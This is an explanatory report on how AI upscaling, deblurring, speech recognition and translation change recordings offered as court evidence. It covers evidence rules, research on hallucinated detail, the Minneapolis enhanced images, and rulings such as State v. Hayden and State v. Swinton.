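# AI Enhancement, Transcription and Translation of Recordings Used as Evidence in Court

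## How a recording becomes evidence, and what "assistive" processing means

Audio and video recordings often pass through software before they reach a courtroom. An examiner may enhance a video by brightening it, sharpening it or removing noise from its soundtrack. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and machine translation turns text or speech in one language into another. Lawyers tend to offer the results as help in seeing, hearing or reading the recording, rather than as new evidence or an expert's opinion. Processing offered on those terms is called an assistive transformation. The source recording is the file as captured, or an exact copy of it. Much of the software now relies on trained models, which produce a likely image, sentence or translation from patterns in their training data. It is hard to know whether such output still has the content of the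 source, and whether anyone would notice if it did not.

Recorded evidence is common in court. The Visual Evidence Lab's *Video's Day in Court* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of judges, lawyers, psychologists and forensic experts at the University of Colorado Boulder, cites a US Justice Department estimate that about 80 percent of criminal cases included video evidence as of 2016. The university's announcement, *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025), puts the figure at more than 80 percent of all court cases, which the estimate does not support. For *Challenges in Appellate Review of Video- and Audio-Recorded Trial Evidence* (2025), Sabatino, a New Jersey appellate judge, searched American court opinions for the phrase "video evidence" and found it in 140 opinions from 2009 and 1,237 from 2023. Sabatino thinks the number of cases with such evidence is probably much higher, since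 the search caught only that exact phrase.

According to the Visual Evidence Lab, US state and federal courts have no clear and consistent guidelines for storing, presenting or using video, and no shared understanding of which enhancements are reliable enough to allow. In 2023, an AI-enhanced recording played a key role in a Florida retrial that ended in conviction, but in 2024 a Washington State judge barred an AI-enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*.

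### From the phone to the jury

Suppose a bystander films two men quarrelling outside a bar at night. The bystander is some distance away, the picture is dark and blurred, traffic drowns out much of the sound, and the men are shouting in a mixture of Spanish and English. Prosecutors later charge one of them with stabbing the other. The verdict may depend on a few of the shouted words and on whether a dark shape in the accused man's hand is a knife or a phone.

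The phone's file is the source recording. The phone discarded some detail when it compressed the picture and sound to save them. An investigator copies the file and computes a hash (a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents) for both the source and the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is exact. Later work uses this working copy, so the source stays unchanged.

An analyst then makes an enhanced copy, brightening the picture, enlarging the area around the hand and reducing the traffic noise. A person or an ASR system transcribes the words, deciding who spoke each line and what to mark as unintelligible. Sabatino complains that the transcripts that reach appeal judges may be full of "indiscernibles", misidentified speakers and other mistakes. A translator then puts the Spanish lines into English. If the translator works from the transcript rather than the recording, any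 misheard word carries over into the English. Finally, a lawyer offers some or all of these items at trial, the judge rules on each, and those admitted become exhibits.

By then there are five versions of the same half minute, and American federal law governs which of them may prove what the recording contains. Rule 1002, the best evidence rule, requires a party who wants to prove the content of a recording to produce the original. Rule 1003 allows a duplicate instead in most circumstances. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) defines a duplicate as a counterpart made by a process that "accurately reproduces the original". The working copy easily meets this definition. The enhanced copy is harder to classify because the two sides may disagree about whether it accurately reproduces the original.

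### Evidence and aids to understanding it

Not everything a jury sees is evidence. In a 2023 report, the rules committee of the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the US federal courts, distinguished "demonstrative evidence", which the court admits and the jury may use to decide disputed facts, from "illustrative aids", which only help the jury understand other evidence. The committee conceded that the line is "sometimes a difficult one to draw" and that no rule set standards for illustrative aids.

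Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, governs illustrative aids. A judge may allow an aid unless the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury or delay substantially outweighs its usefulness. The aid is not evidence, and jurors may not have it during deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause.

Because aids are not evidence, the other side does not receive them in pretrial discovery. An earlier draft of the rule would have required advance notice, but the committee removed the requirement after practising lawyers objected to the burden, according to the report to the Judicial Conference. A lawyer who presents a sharpened clip as an aid can't claim that it proves anything, but may face less scrutiny before trial.

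Transcripts of English speech are the standard example of an aid. The Ninth Circuit's *2.6 Transcript of Recording in English*, a model instruction for federal judges in the western states, tells jurors that "the recording is the evidence, not the transcript", and that they must rely on what they hear if the two differ. The court then takes the transcripts back. In *United States v. Fuentes-Montijo* (9th Cir. 1995), the trial judge gave the usual reason, which is that every juror is "just as capable as the person preparing the transcript" of telling what the speakers are saying.

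Describing a transcript as an aid is fair when the recording is clear, but the description fits poorly when the recording is indistinct, meaning that listeners who do not know its content cannot reliably make out the words. Jurors who hear only traffic and a raised voice can get the words only from the transcript, so it functions as evidence even though the law treats it as an aid.

The Ninth Circuit reverses the rule for foreign speech. When nobody disputes the translation, judges using its *2.7 Transcript of Recording in Foreign Language* tell jurors that the English translation is the evidence and that they must accept it, even if they speak the language and understood something different. When the parties do dispute it, the court's *2.8 Disputed Transcript of Recording in Foreign Language* leaves accuracy to the jurors, who may consider the translator's training and the audibility of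 the recording but still not their own knowledge of the language. In the bar video, jurors could therefore reject the transcript of the shouted English sentence but not an undisputed translation of the Spanish reply two seconds later.

By contrast, Richter (2023) found in *Lost in Translation* that the vast majority of federal appeal courts to consider the question admit English translations as evidence in their own right when the recording is also admitted, and that a few do so without the recording. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Chavez* (2020) shows what can go wrong when the recording is left out. A Wyoming jury convicted Randolfo Chavez of selling methamphetamine after prosecutors relied on three transcripts of largely Spanish conversations. The jury never heard the audio, and the judge told jurors that they were not free to reject the translation. Nobody at trial disclosed who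 had prepared the transcripts. In one passage, thirty-eight English words appeared beside four Spanish words and a mark for "unintelligible".

The Tenth Circuit ordered a new trial, holding that the recording is the primary evidence of its own content and that a translation may be admitted only alongside it. Richter objects that a recording conveys no content to jurors who do not speak its language. That is true of most jurors, but admitting the recording also puts it in the record, where a bilingual lawyer or an appeal court's interpreter can check the English against it.

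### The tests a recording must pass

Four American tests recur in disputes over processed recordings. Rule 901, on authentication, requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. Rule 702 requires a party offering expert testimony to show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* standard, after the 1993 Supreme Court decision that made trial judges responsible for screening scientific evidence for validity. Some states keep the older *Frye* test, from a 1923 federal appeal decision, which requires a novel scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing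 the issues or misleading the jury.

A recording is usually easy to authenticate, because the bystander who filmed it can testify to having done so. But that testimony does not establish whether a shape in the enhanced frame came from the street or from the software. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) accordingly treats machine learning as a problem of reliability rather than authenticity, and this reasoning underlies the proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence. Courts, however, have traditionally applied reliability tests to expert testimony. If a lawyer offers an enhanced clip as a clearer view of footage already in evidence, and no opponent objects, its reliability might never be tested.

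English courts, which have adopted neither *Frye* nor *Daubert*, consider whether an expert's opinion has a sufficiently reliable basis. Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 also allows them to exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings unfair.

Australian practice stands out for its use of police transcripts. *Transcripts of indistinct audio recordings* (McMahon and Fraser, 2023) traces this practice to *Butera*, a 1987 decision in which the High Court allowed transcripts to help jurors perceive a tape, but not as evidence of the conversation. Detectives may prepare such transcripts as "ad hoc experts" because they have listened to the material many times. But in a 2021 ruling in *DPP v Roberts*, a murder case, the judge gave "particularly limited weight" to transcripts that an outside agency had made and investigating detectives had then amended. The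 judge listened personally to the disputed passages.

### The low-risk assumption

There is a serious case for treating assistive processing as low-risk. The source recording survives, and either side can play it. A person also checks the output before the jury relies on it. In the Australian procedure that McMahon and Fraser describe, the defence is expected to go through the transcript and negotiate an agreed version with the prosecution, and the judge listens to the recording if they cannot agree. The jurors still watch, listen and decide guilt for themselves. The processing only helps them see or hear, much like a juror's glasses, which courts accept without a validation study. On this view, a bad enhancement does little harm because comparison with the source will expose it, while a ban on good ones would leave jurors struggling to make out footage that might have cleared a defendant.

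The argument depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Does the process add content, or does it only make existing content easier to perceive?
2. Would the person checking the output notice an error?
3. Does the fact-finder (the jury, or the judge where there is none) actually go back to the source?

The comparison with glasses assumes a favorable answer to question 1. Glasses bend light that came from the scene, but a trained model also uses patterns learned from many other scenes, so it can add a plausible blade or a fluent sentence that has no basis in the recording.

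A court needs meaning preservation, the property that a transformation leaves unchanged every fact in the recording on which the case depends. A transformation can add or remove data and still preserve meaning. Brightening a video, for example, changes nearly every pixel but may do no harm. The Spanish phrase *no lo maté* means "I didn't kill him", but with a comma after the first word it means "No, I killed him". A transcript could get all three words right and still reverse the evidence if the software or the typist missed a pause. Whether a transformation preserves meaning also depends on the case. An enhancement that turned a parked car from blue to black would be harmless in the stabbing trial but possibly decisive in a hit-and-run.

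Even a simple transformation can fail this standard. Slow motion need not invent anything, but research reviewed by the Visual Evidence Lab found that it makes an action look more deliberate. New Jersey's highest court nonetheless upheld slowed playback at a jury's request in *State v. Knight* (2024), which Sabatino cites as an example of how replay can assist a jury. Slowed playback can help if the dispute is over who threw the punch, but if the dispute is over intent, it alters one of the facts the case depends on, the speed of the movement.

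Priming complicates questions 2 and 3. It occurs when a suggested wording or context changes what a person then hears or sees. McMahon and Fraser, a legal scholar and a linguist, point to decades of research showing that a transcript heavily influences what listeners hear in indistinct audio. A lawyer who checks the recording with the transcript in hand is therefore likely to hear the transcript's words and feel confident about them, whether or not the speakers said them. The same applies to a judge, and to a juror told to trust his or her own ears. Going back to the original recording does not undo the effect, because the listener still has the suggested words in mind. McMahon and Fraser cite *R v Murrell*, a 2001 appeal in New South Wales, as an example of a demonstrably misleading transcript that had passed all the safeguards and reached the jury as an aid.

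## How AI upscaling and deblurring create detail

AI upscaling and deblurring are both meant to replace detail that a camera lost. Upscaling increases the number of pixels in an image or video, and AI upscaling fills the new pixels with a trained model's predictions. Researchers usually call this super-resolution. Deblurring keeps the number of pixels the same and is meant to undo the smearing caused by poor focus or movement.

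### What the camera loses

A short equation describes the loss:

y = D(x) + n

Here x is the true scene in full detail and y is the recording. D stands for everything that blurs the scene and reduces it to fewer pixels (downsampling), and n is noise, the random variation that a sensor adds, especially in the dark. Enhancement software must work back from y to x, usually with only a rough estimate of D and no record of n. Even if D is known exactly and there is no noise, there may be no single answer, because D can turn many different scenes into the same recording. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed.

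Suppose a camera records one pixel where the full scene would need four, in a two-by-two square, and that the recorded value is their average. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the camera records 100. The four values could have been 100, 100, 100, 100, which is an even gray. They could also have been 40, 160, 40, 160, which is a dark column beside a light one, or 160, 40, 160, 40, which is the same edge reversed. In whole numbers, 8,752,741 sets of four values average exactly 100, and the recording fits all of them equally well. In the bar video, the even gray might be part of a sleeve, and the edge might be the edge of a blade.

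Researchers usually test a harder case, a fourfold enlargement in each direction. Enlarging an image from 128 by 128 pixels to 512 by 512 increases the number of pixels from 16,384 to 262,144, or 16 times as many. The original has only one pixel for every 16 in the enlarged image, and software has to calculate the rest.

Blur removes detail more gradually. If a row of fine stripes has pixel values of 40, 160, 40, 160, a blur that mixes each pixel equally with its neighbor turns every pixel to 100, and the stripes disappear. If the mix is 60 percent to 40, the row becomes 88, 112, 88, 112, and the stripes are faint but present. Software that has the right figures for the mix can multiply the remaining contrast by five and restore the real stripes. It also multiplies any noise with the same alternating pattern by five, so false stripes may hide the real ones in a dark, grainy video. Deblurring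 can therefore recover real detail when the blur is mild and known and the picture is clean. Otherwise, a deblurring program has to fill in missing detail, as an upscaler does.

Compression removes further detail from an image. JPEG, the common format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and stores the fine variation within each block coarsely or not at all. Video formats work in a similar way. Heavy compression turns the blocks into flat patches with false edges between them, and an upscaler may sharpen one of those edges as if it were part of the scene. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) lists strong compression among the reasons that characters in surveillance footage blur, distort and merge with their background.

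### Where the new pixels come from

Interpolation is the oldest method. The standard version, bicubic interpolation, calculates each new pixel from the sixteen nearest recorded ones, using fixed weights that depend only on distance. It involves no training, and repeating it gives the same result. If a recorded pixel with a value of 100 sits among others of 100, the new pixels are all 100. Any stripes in the scene that the recording missed stay lost, but the viewer sees a blur and knows that detail is missing. The method can also add a thin halo along a sharp edge, an artifact that occurs because some of the weights are negative.

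A second method combines several frames of the same object. Suppose everything around the four pixels is an even 100, and the phone shifts right by half a recorded pixel between two frames. The recorded pixel now covers the right-hand column of the four and the column beyond it. If the scene was even gray, the second frame records 100 again. The dark-then-light edge gives 130, the average of 160, 160, 100 and 100, and the reversed edge gives 70. The three scenes produce the same value in the first frame but different values in the second, so the detail in the combined picture comes from measurement.

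The third method is a network trained to minimize average error. Developers shrink sharp images and adjust the network until its enlargements differ as little as possible from the originals, usually measured by the squared difference at each pixel. If the two striped patterns were equally common in the training images, a network that always produced 40, 160, 40, 160 would be exactly right half the time and wrong by 120 at every pixel the other half, for an average squared error of 7,200. A network that always produced 100 at every pixel would always be wrong by 60, for an average of 3,600. Training therefore favors the blurred result, even though no training image looked like it.

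If the first pattern appeared in nine of ten training images, the output with the lowest average error changes to 52, 148, 52, 148, which is a fairly crisp edge. The edge comes from the training images, because the recording still contains only the value 100.

Generative models, the fourth type, produce one plausible picture instead of an average. Some are trained against a second network that distinguishes real photographs from artificial ones. Diffusion models, now more common, start from random noise and remove it in steps, using the low-resolution image as a guide. In the example, a generative model would produce either 40, 160, 40, 160 or the reverse, both of which are sharp but one of which is wrong. Detail of this kind is a hallucination, meaning convincing output with no basis in the recording. Both versions shrink back to exactly 100, so degrading the output again and comparing it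 with the source would not reveal the error.

### The perception–distortion trade-off

Better engineering will not remove the choice between blur and invented detail. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that every possible method involves this choice whenever the recording does not fully determine the scene.

They distinguish two qualities that people tend to confuse when they call a picture good. Distortion is the difference between the true scene x and the restored picture z, written Δ(x, z), averaged over many pictures. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored pictures, as a group, resemble real photographs, whether or not they match the scenes that were photographed. A program that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would have perfect perceptual quality.

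Blau and Michaeli tie the second idea to a guessing game in which a judge has to say whether a picture is real or restored. The best possible judge is right with probability ½ + ½d, where d is a distance between the statistical distribution of real pictures and that of restored ones. When d is zero, the judge can do no better than a coin toss. They then define the trade-off, written here with t for the largest average distortion allowed:

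P(t) = min d(p(x), p(z)), subject to E[Δ(x, z)] ≤ t

P(t) is the smallest gap from real photographs that any method can achieve while keeping its average distortion, E[Δ(x, z)], at or below t. Blau and Michaeli proved that P(t) never rises as t grows, for any measure of distortion. A method at this limit can produce more realistic images only by becoming less accurate on average. For most ways of measuring d, the curve is also convex, so the last improvements in realism require giving up the most accuracy.

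In the striped-pixel example, the blur had an average squared error of 3,600 and looked like no real scene. The sampled stripes looked entirely real but had double the error, 7,200. Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than double the lowest achievable average squared error. That increase may be acceptable in a holiday photograph. In a trial, the two images also differ in a way that squared error doesn't measure, because the blur leaves the jury uncertain about the edge, while the sharp picture removes that uncertainty and is wrong half the time.

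The theorem concerns averages and the best possible methods, so it doesn't show that every sharp picture is inaccurate. A mediocre program can become both more accurate and more realistic until it reaches the limit. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 upscalers at fourfold enlargement and found a trade-off between accuracy and realism only among the leading ones. None was both highly accurate and highly realistic. They also trained a series of programs to remove noise from images of handwritten digits, giving realism more weight each time, and the output moved gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. Developers choose a point on that scale when they train a product, and a lawyer can't tell from the finished picture which point they chose.

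Restoration can also erase things. In the same digit experiment, Blau and Michaeli tried a common rule that returns the most probable image. Only about one in eleven training images was blank, but the rule returned blanks more often as the noise increased. Each handwritten digit is slightly different, while all blanks are identical, so a blank was the most probable single image. By the same logic, a program could remove a small, unusual object from a man's hand.

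*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli later extended the idea to compression by limiting the amount of data. A video format designed to look good in very small files involves the same trade-off between accuracy and realism, and could fill in texture that the file never stored.

### How much false detail upscalers add

In *Hallucination Score*, Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured false detail in enlarged versions of ordinary photographs. They asked 11 people to rate 276 images, 92 from each of three generative upscalers, on a scale from 1 for severe false detail to 5 for little or none. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the images with the originals for comparison. Its ratings differed from the human average about as much as individual people's did. Across a test set of 3,000 images, bicubic interpolation averaged 4.67, and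 the three generative models averaged 3.36, 2.99 and 2.54. An error-minimizing network averaged only 3.38, so avoiding generative models does not alone prevent false detail.

Ren and colleagues' definition is lenient by a court's standards. It accepts new texture as long as an observer would not notice it as out of place, but in a trial the false details that nobody notices are the most dangerous.

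In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition that also counts lost or altered content. They shrank 90 photographs from 512 to 128 pixels a side, enlarged them again with six generative models, and had 200 people compare the 540 results with the originals, with about 20 ratings per result. Among standard measures of image quality, the best had a correlation of only 0.30 with these ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for MUSIQ, which grades a picture without comparing it to an original, was about zero. In one example, a standard measure gave a better score to an enlargement that had turned a building into a rock formation. A vendor's quality score is therefore poor evidence that an enhancement is accurate.

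Ryou and colleagues built a measure in which an AI model writes questions about each picture and checks whether the answers still hold in the other. Its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ratings. By this measure, bicubic interpolation did better than all six generative models on two further sets of photographs, although the newest model came close, at 1.02 against 0.99 on one set (lower is better). When they retrained that model partly on a version of their score, it improved to 0.95, better than bicubic. This suggests that developers can reduce false detail if they train for it, though a model trained on a score tends to do well on that score. The measure also requires the original scene in full detail, which nobody has for a real crime.

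### Number plates

Number plates are a useful test of upscaling because each has one right answer. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025) recorded 10,000 sequences with a roadside camera in Curitiba, Brazil, each with five frames of a distant plate and five of the same plate close up. The distant plates were typically 35 to 49 pixels wide, or five to seven pixels for each of the seven characters. The team upscaled the distant frames to twice their width and height, ran plate-reading software on the results, and scored the readings from 4,005 sequences kept out of training.

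| Image given to the reading software | All seven characters right | At least five right |
|---|---|---|
| One distant frame, no upscaling | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| One distant frame, general upscaler (Real-ESRGAN) | 20.2% | 71.8% |
| One distant frame, upscaler built for plates (LCDNet) | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Five distant frames, LCDNet, vote on each character | 42.3% | 86.9% |
| One close frame | 85.2% | 99.8% |

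Upscaling helped. The distant frames held traces of the characters that the reading software could not use directly, and a network trained on thousands of plates turned those traces into legible shapes. But even with the best upscaler, seven plates in ten still had at least one wrong character after single-frame processing. The wrong characters came out as clear letters. In the examples that Nascimento and colleagues show, a W became a K, a B became an R or an H, and a Q became an O. If five of the seven characters are correct, an investigator has a good lead to check against the make and color of the car, but a jury that sees seven clear characters has no reason to suspect that two are wrong.

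The study also shows that a developer's own figures may be a poor guide to performance on real footage. One upscaler designed for plates scored 93.9 percent on images that its developers had degraded artificially, but only 19.6 percent on the Curitiba footage.

Results have improved since. In the 2026 contest that Laroca and colleagues ran, 99 teams tried to read 3,000 plates, each from five distant frames, including some filmed at night and in rain. The winners got 82.13 percent completely right and about 536 plates wrong, while the average team got 61.3 percent right. The third-placed team scored 80.17 percent without upscaling, by reading the five small frames directly and putting the readings to a vote. Software can therefore get most of the information out of such footage without producing a sharper picture.

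In the contest, the second- and fifth-placed teams forced their answers to fit the pattern of letters and digits on Brazilian plates. This raises accuracy, but a wrong answer then looks like a valid plate and may belong to another driver. The programs' confidence scores also did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The winning program's average confidence was only 6.67 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the third-placed program's was 2.38 points higher.

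### Faces

Faces are harder to restore than license plates because they aren't made up of a fixed set of characters. In *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report that beyond eightfold enlargement, where each recorded pixel is stretched over 64 displayed ones, much of the information that identifies a person is often lost. Their method masks the face in the poor image, because its cues are unreliable, and rebuilds it from a reference picture and from identity features taken from good photographs of the person. This may work well for a damaged family portrait, but in a criminal case it would be circular, because an investigator who supplied the suspect's photograph would get back a sharp picture of the suspect.

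Other researchers merge several poor images of one face. *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) does this because a single surveillance image holds too little information. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026), which also addresses surveillance, describes recovering a reliable identity as "quite challenging". Merging images makes sense only if someone has already established that they all show the same person, and in many trials that is disputed.

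### When several frames recover real detail

The five-frame results are fair evidence for enhancement. In the Curitiba study, voting across five frames raised the share of plates read fully correctly from 29.9 to 42.3 percent. Laroca and colleagues found that the main thing the strongest contest entries shared was good use of all five frames. Each extra frame is another measurement, so an examiner who combines frames can recover detail that no single frame contains.

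This works only if the frames differ by a fraction of a pixel, as they do when someone holds a phone in an unsteady hand. A fixed camera pointed at a parked car samples the same points in every frame, so averaging its frames reduces noise but adds no finer detail. The software must also align the frames very precisely, which is feasible for a flat, rigid number plate but much harder for a hand closing around an object. Finally, the detail must have survived the lens and the compression. Video formats often store a frame mostly as changes from its neighbors, so ten frames may all contain the same data.

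The quality of the original footage still limits how much upscaling can recover. Using the same upscaler and five-frame vote, Nascimento and colleagues read every character correctly on 61.4 percent of plates from video 1,920 pixels wide and 23.5 percent from video 1,280 pixels wide.

A product can also combine frames and then use a generative model to fill the remaining gaps. The term "multi-frame" on a box or in an expert's report therefore does not show whether a particular edge came from the other frames or from the training data.

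### Frames and pixels that no one asked for

Some software generates whole frames to produce smooth slow motion. A camera running at 30 frames per second records one picture every 33 milliseconds. To reach 120 frames per second, a program inserts three new frames between each real pair, so three quarters of the frames are calculated. The usual technique estimates how far each patch of the picture moved between two real frames and places it partway along that path. If a man jerked his hand toward his pocket and back between two real frames, neither would show the movement, and the inserted frames would show his hand at rest. A dispute over who moved first could depend on such unrecorded movements.

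A phone can also process a recording before saving it as a file. Most phone sensors record only one of three colors at each pixel, and the phone calculates the other two from neighboring pixels. Many phones then merge a rapid burst of frames, remove noise, sharpen edges and enlarge the center of the picture if the user has zoomed in. An examiner can't detect these steps by comparing hashes. The source recording may therefore contain predicted detail even though nobody has enhanced it.

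How much of that detail is invented depends on the phone. Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked for Samsung, judged in 2025 that generative upscalers could not yet be trusted for digital zoom because they can change text or turn one face into another. They said such errors could alienate users, who would find a damaged picture worse than a blurry one. A manufacturer with a better model might take the risk, and the phone's owner might never learn of the change.

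### The Minneapolis images

In January 2026 the public saw these failures in pictures of two killings by federal agents in Minneapolis. On January 24 agents shot Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the footage is blurry at the decisive moment, and someone ran a frame through an AI enhancer. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the result with the video. In the enhanced version one agent had no head or hands, a leg had merged with a gun on the ground, and the toe of a boot looked like a jagged rock. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, noted that these errors were sharp where the original was indistinct.

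People shared the AI-altered picture thousands of times. Goldhamer and Chopra (2026) reported in *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* that Senator Dick Durbin displayed it during a speech on the Senate floor. The real video was freely available throughout, but many people did not check it. They were not jurors under instruction, and the tools were consumer products used by amateurs. A forensic examiner would be expected to keep the source and document each step, but careful records would not have changed what the model put in the picture.

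A video that circulated as "AI enhanced" went further, appearing to show Pretti's gun firing in an agent's hand. Duke (2026), in *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand*, found that an AI tool had generated it from real footage, and that the muzzle flash, smoke and sparks were not a true record of the event. After the earlier shooting of Renee Good, people used AI to remove the mask from an agent's face. The software had no information about the face underneath, so it generated an invented one. According to CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026), this image helped lead people to accuse Steve Grove, the publisher of a Minneapolis newspaper, who had nothing to do with the shooting. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, reported that a Missouri gun shop owner of the same name had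 to explain that he had never been to Minnesota.

The enhanced pictures of Pretti's gun are closest to what a court might face. Officials disagreed about whether Pretti had been brandishing the gun or agents had already taken it when they fired, so its position and appearance mattered. After the Department of Homeland Security released a photograph of the gun, people enhanced the blurry footage to look for a match. CP24 quotes Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat as saying the tools produced sharp, detailed images of a weapon that did not match the real one. Unlike the headless agent, a plausible gun has no obvious error to alert a viewer, but in this case people could compare it with the department's photograph.

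## How courts have ruled on enhanced images and video

American courts were admitting computer-enhanced images decades before AI upscaling, usually after an examiner testified that the software had added nothing to the picture. That testimony was plausible for the filters of the 1990s but is much harder to give about a trained model. In 2024, a Washington State judge refused to let a jury see a video enhanced by such a model.

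### The palm print in *State v. Hayden*

In May 1995 police in Kirkland, Washington, found a student, Dawn Fehring, dead in her apartment, with bloody handprints on the bed sheet. An examiner stained the prints with a dye that reacts with blood, but they were still too faint to show the eight points of comparison required for an identification. Erik Berg of the Tacoma police photographed the cloth digitally and filtered out its pattern and background color. According to CBS News, the filters came from Adobe Photoshop and Berg's own program, More Hits. The examiner then found twelve points of comparison on a fingerprint and more than forty on a palm print, and matched both prints to Eric Hayden, who lived one floor up.

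Hayden appealed, arguing that the technique was too new to be generally accepted, as the *Frye* test requires. Kennedy (1998) rejected this argument in *State v. Hayden*, writing for the Washington Court of Appeals. The judge described Berg's filtering as subtractive because it removed or reduced parts of the image and added nothing. This kind of "image enhancement" only makes what is there more usable, whereas "image restoration" adds things that are not there, "based upon preconceived ideas about what the end result should look like". The description of restoration fits a modern AI upscaler well, except that the upscaler adds detail based on its training data rather than on preconceived ideas.

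The prosecution offered little evidence that the technique was accepted, only two witnesses and five articles, and the defense offered nothing. Kennedy let stand an unchallenged finding that the technique was 100 percent reliable with no margin of error, although Berg had never before taken a print from fabric. A subtractive filter may also remove real ridges along with the weave. The appeal judges' own examination of the sheet supports the ruling better. They could see a handprint on it and found nothing in the enhanced picture that was missing from the cloth.

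### One test for two kinds of image in *State v. Swinton*

Connecticut prosecutors accused Alfred Swinton of biting and strangling Carla Terry in Hartford in 1991. They offered autopsy photographs of the bite mark, enhanced with a program called Lucis, and Photoshop overlays that placed tracings or see-through pictures of Swinton's teeth over the mark. In 2004 the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to admit the Lucis photographs but should have excluded the overlays.

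It is tempting to read the decision as a line between enhanced images, which are acceptable, and generated ones, which are not. The opinion, which FindLaw's *State of Connecticut v. Alfred Swinton* reproduces, doesn't support that reading. The judges could not be sure how far Lucis had blurred the difference between presenting evidence and creating it, so they treated both sets of exhibits as computer-generated and applied one standard. The party offering such an exhibit needs a witness who understands the process well enough to face cross-examination about it, and the trial judge weighs six factors:

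1. whether the field accepts the equipment as standard, and whether it was in working order;
2. whether the operators were qualified;
3. whether they followed proper procedures for the input and output of information;
4. whether the software is reliable;
5. whether they programmed and operated the equipment correctly;
6. whether the exhibit is the output that the party says it is.

The judges took much of this from earlier cases in Arkansas, Georgia and Florida, where courts had admitted enhanced videotape or stills after the technicians who did the work explained it in detail. In the Arkansas case, *Nooner v. State* (1995), one technician had softened the pixels of a still to remove graininess and another had increased the number of pixels per square inch. The court found no sign that the work had changed anyone's face or build.

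Lucis passed the test because of testimony from Timothy Palmbach, a state forensic scientist. He explained that a photograph contains around 255 levels of contrast, that the eye can perceive at most 32, and that Lucis makes a chosen range of levels easier to see. He also repeated the enhancement on a laptop in front of the jury. But he did not know the algorithm and had seen no published error rates. The evidence of accuracy consisted of marketing papers, one article and a single experiment on a bite mark that the prosecution's dental expert, Constantine Karazulas, had made on his own arm.

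The Supreme Court rejected the overlays because Karazulas could not explain how the software produced them. A chemistry professor had made them in Photoshop while Karazulas watched for seven or eight hours. When the trial judge asked about the see-through effect, Karazulas replied, "Judge, you got me." Prosecutors argued that an overlay of two genuine images must also be genuine. The defense called this a "black-box phenomenon", and the court agreed that Swinton should have been able to question someone who knew what happened between input and output. It still upheld the conviction, partly because Karazulas had reached the same opinion before using either program and several witnesses described incriminating remarks by Swinton.

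Swinton was wrongly convicted. In 2018 a judge dismissed the case after DNA tests, including one on swabs from the bite mark, excluded him as the source. Innocence Project's *Connecticut Man Exonerated After Serving 16 Years for a 1991 Murder* (2018) reports that Karazulas now accepts that the bite-mark testimony was not based on science. Joette Katz, who wrote the court's opinion, has since revisited the case in *Junk Science and the Evolution of Criminal Convictions*. The Lucis photographs may have been entirely accurate, but the belief that a dentist could identify a man from a bruise was mistaken. The six factors do not cover what an expert infers from a good picture.

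The court hoped its test would outlast particular programs, and Guthrie and Mitchell (2007) soon applied it, as a thought experiment, to virtual autopsies. The test has a weakness when applied to AI, because a trained operator could run a popular upscaler correctly, keep full notes and satisfy five of the factors even if the output contained a blade that the software had added. Only the fourth factor, reliable software, could keep that output out of evidence, and the court had accepted very little as proof of reliability.

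Connecticut's judges later relied on a distinction they had found too blurred to use in *Swinton*, between technologies that merely present evidence and those that create it. K&L Gates' *State v. Melendez* (2009), a law firm's case summary, describes a drug prosecution in which the court held that unmodified surveillance footage was merely presented, so the camera operator could authenticate it by confirming that it was the same footage. The jury had also seen a modified version, but the court held that any error in admitting it was harmless.

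### Photoshop and the iPad

In 2011, a California appeal court doubted that enhancing images with Photoshop was a scientific technique. In *People v. Saibu*, a robbery and murder case, prosecutors used enhanced stills from surveillance video without first disclosing that they were enhanced, or how. The trial judge admitted the stills but gave the defense a chance to find its own expert. The judge did not hold a *Kelly* hearing, California's version of the *Frye* inquiry. According to K&L Gates' *People v. Saibu*, the appeal court found no error in either decision. The prosecution's expert had used Photoshop for eight years and called it widely available and an essential tool. The court also pointed to a Washington appeal decision that accepted fingerprint enhancement.

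Neither reason is much evidence that these stills were accurate. A filter that removes the weave of a sheet from a palm print may affect a face on compressed video quite differently. Photoshop's popularity also doesn't show that any particular operation in it is accurate. Adobe has since added AI upscaling and generative editing to the program, so an expert who now testifies to having "used Photoshop" might have adjusted the contrast or had a model generate part of the image.

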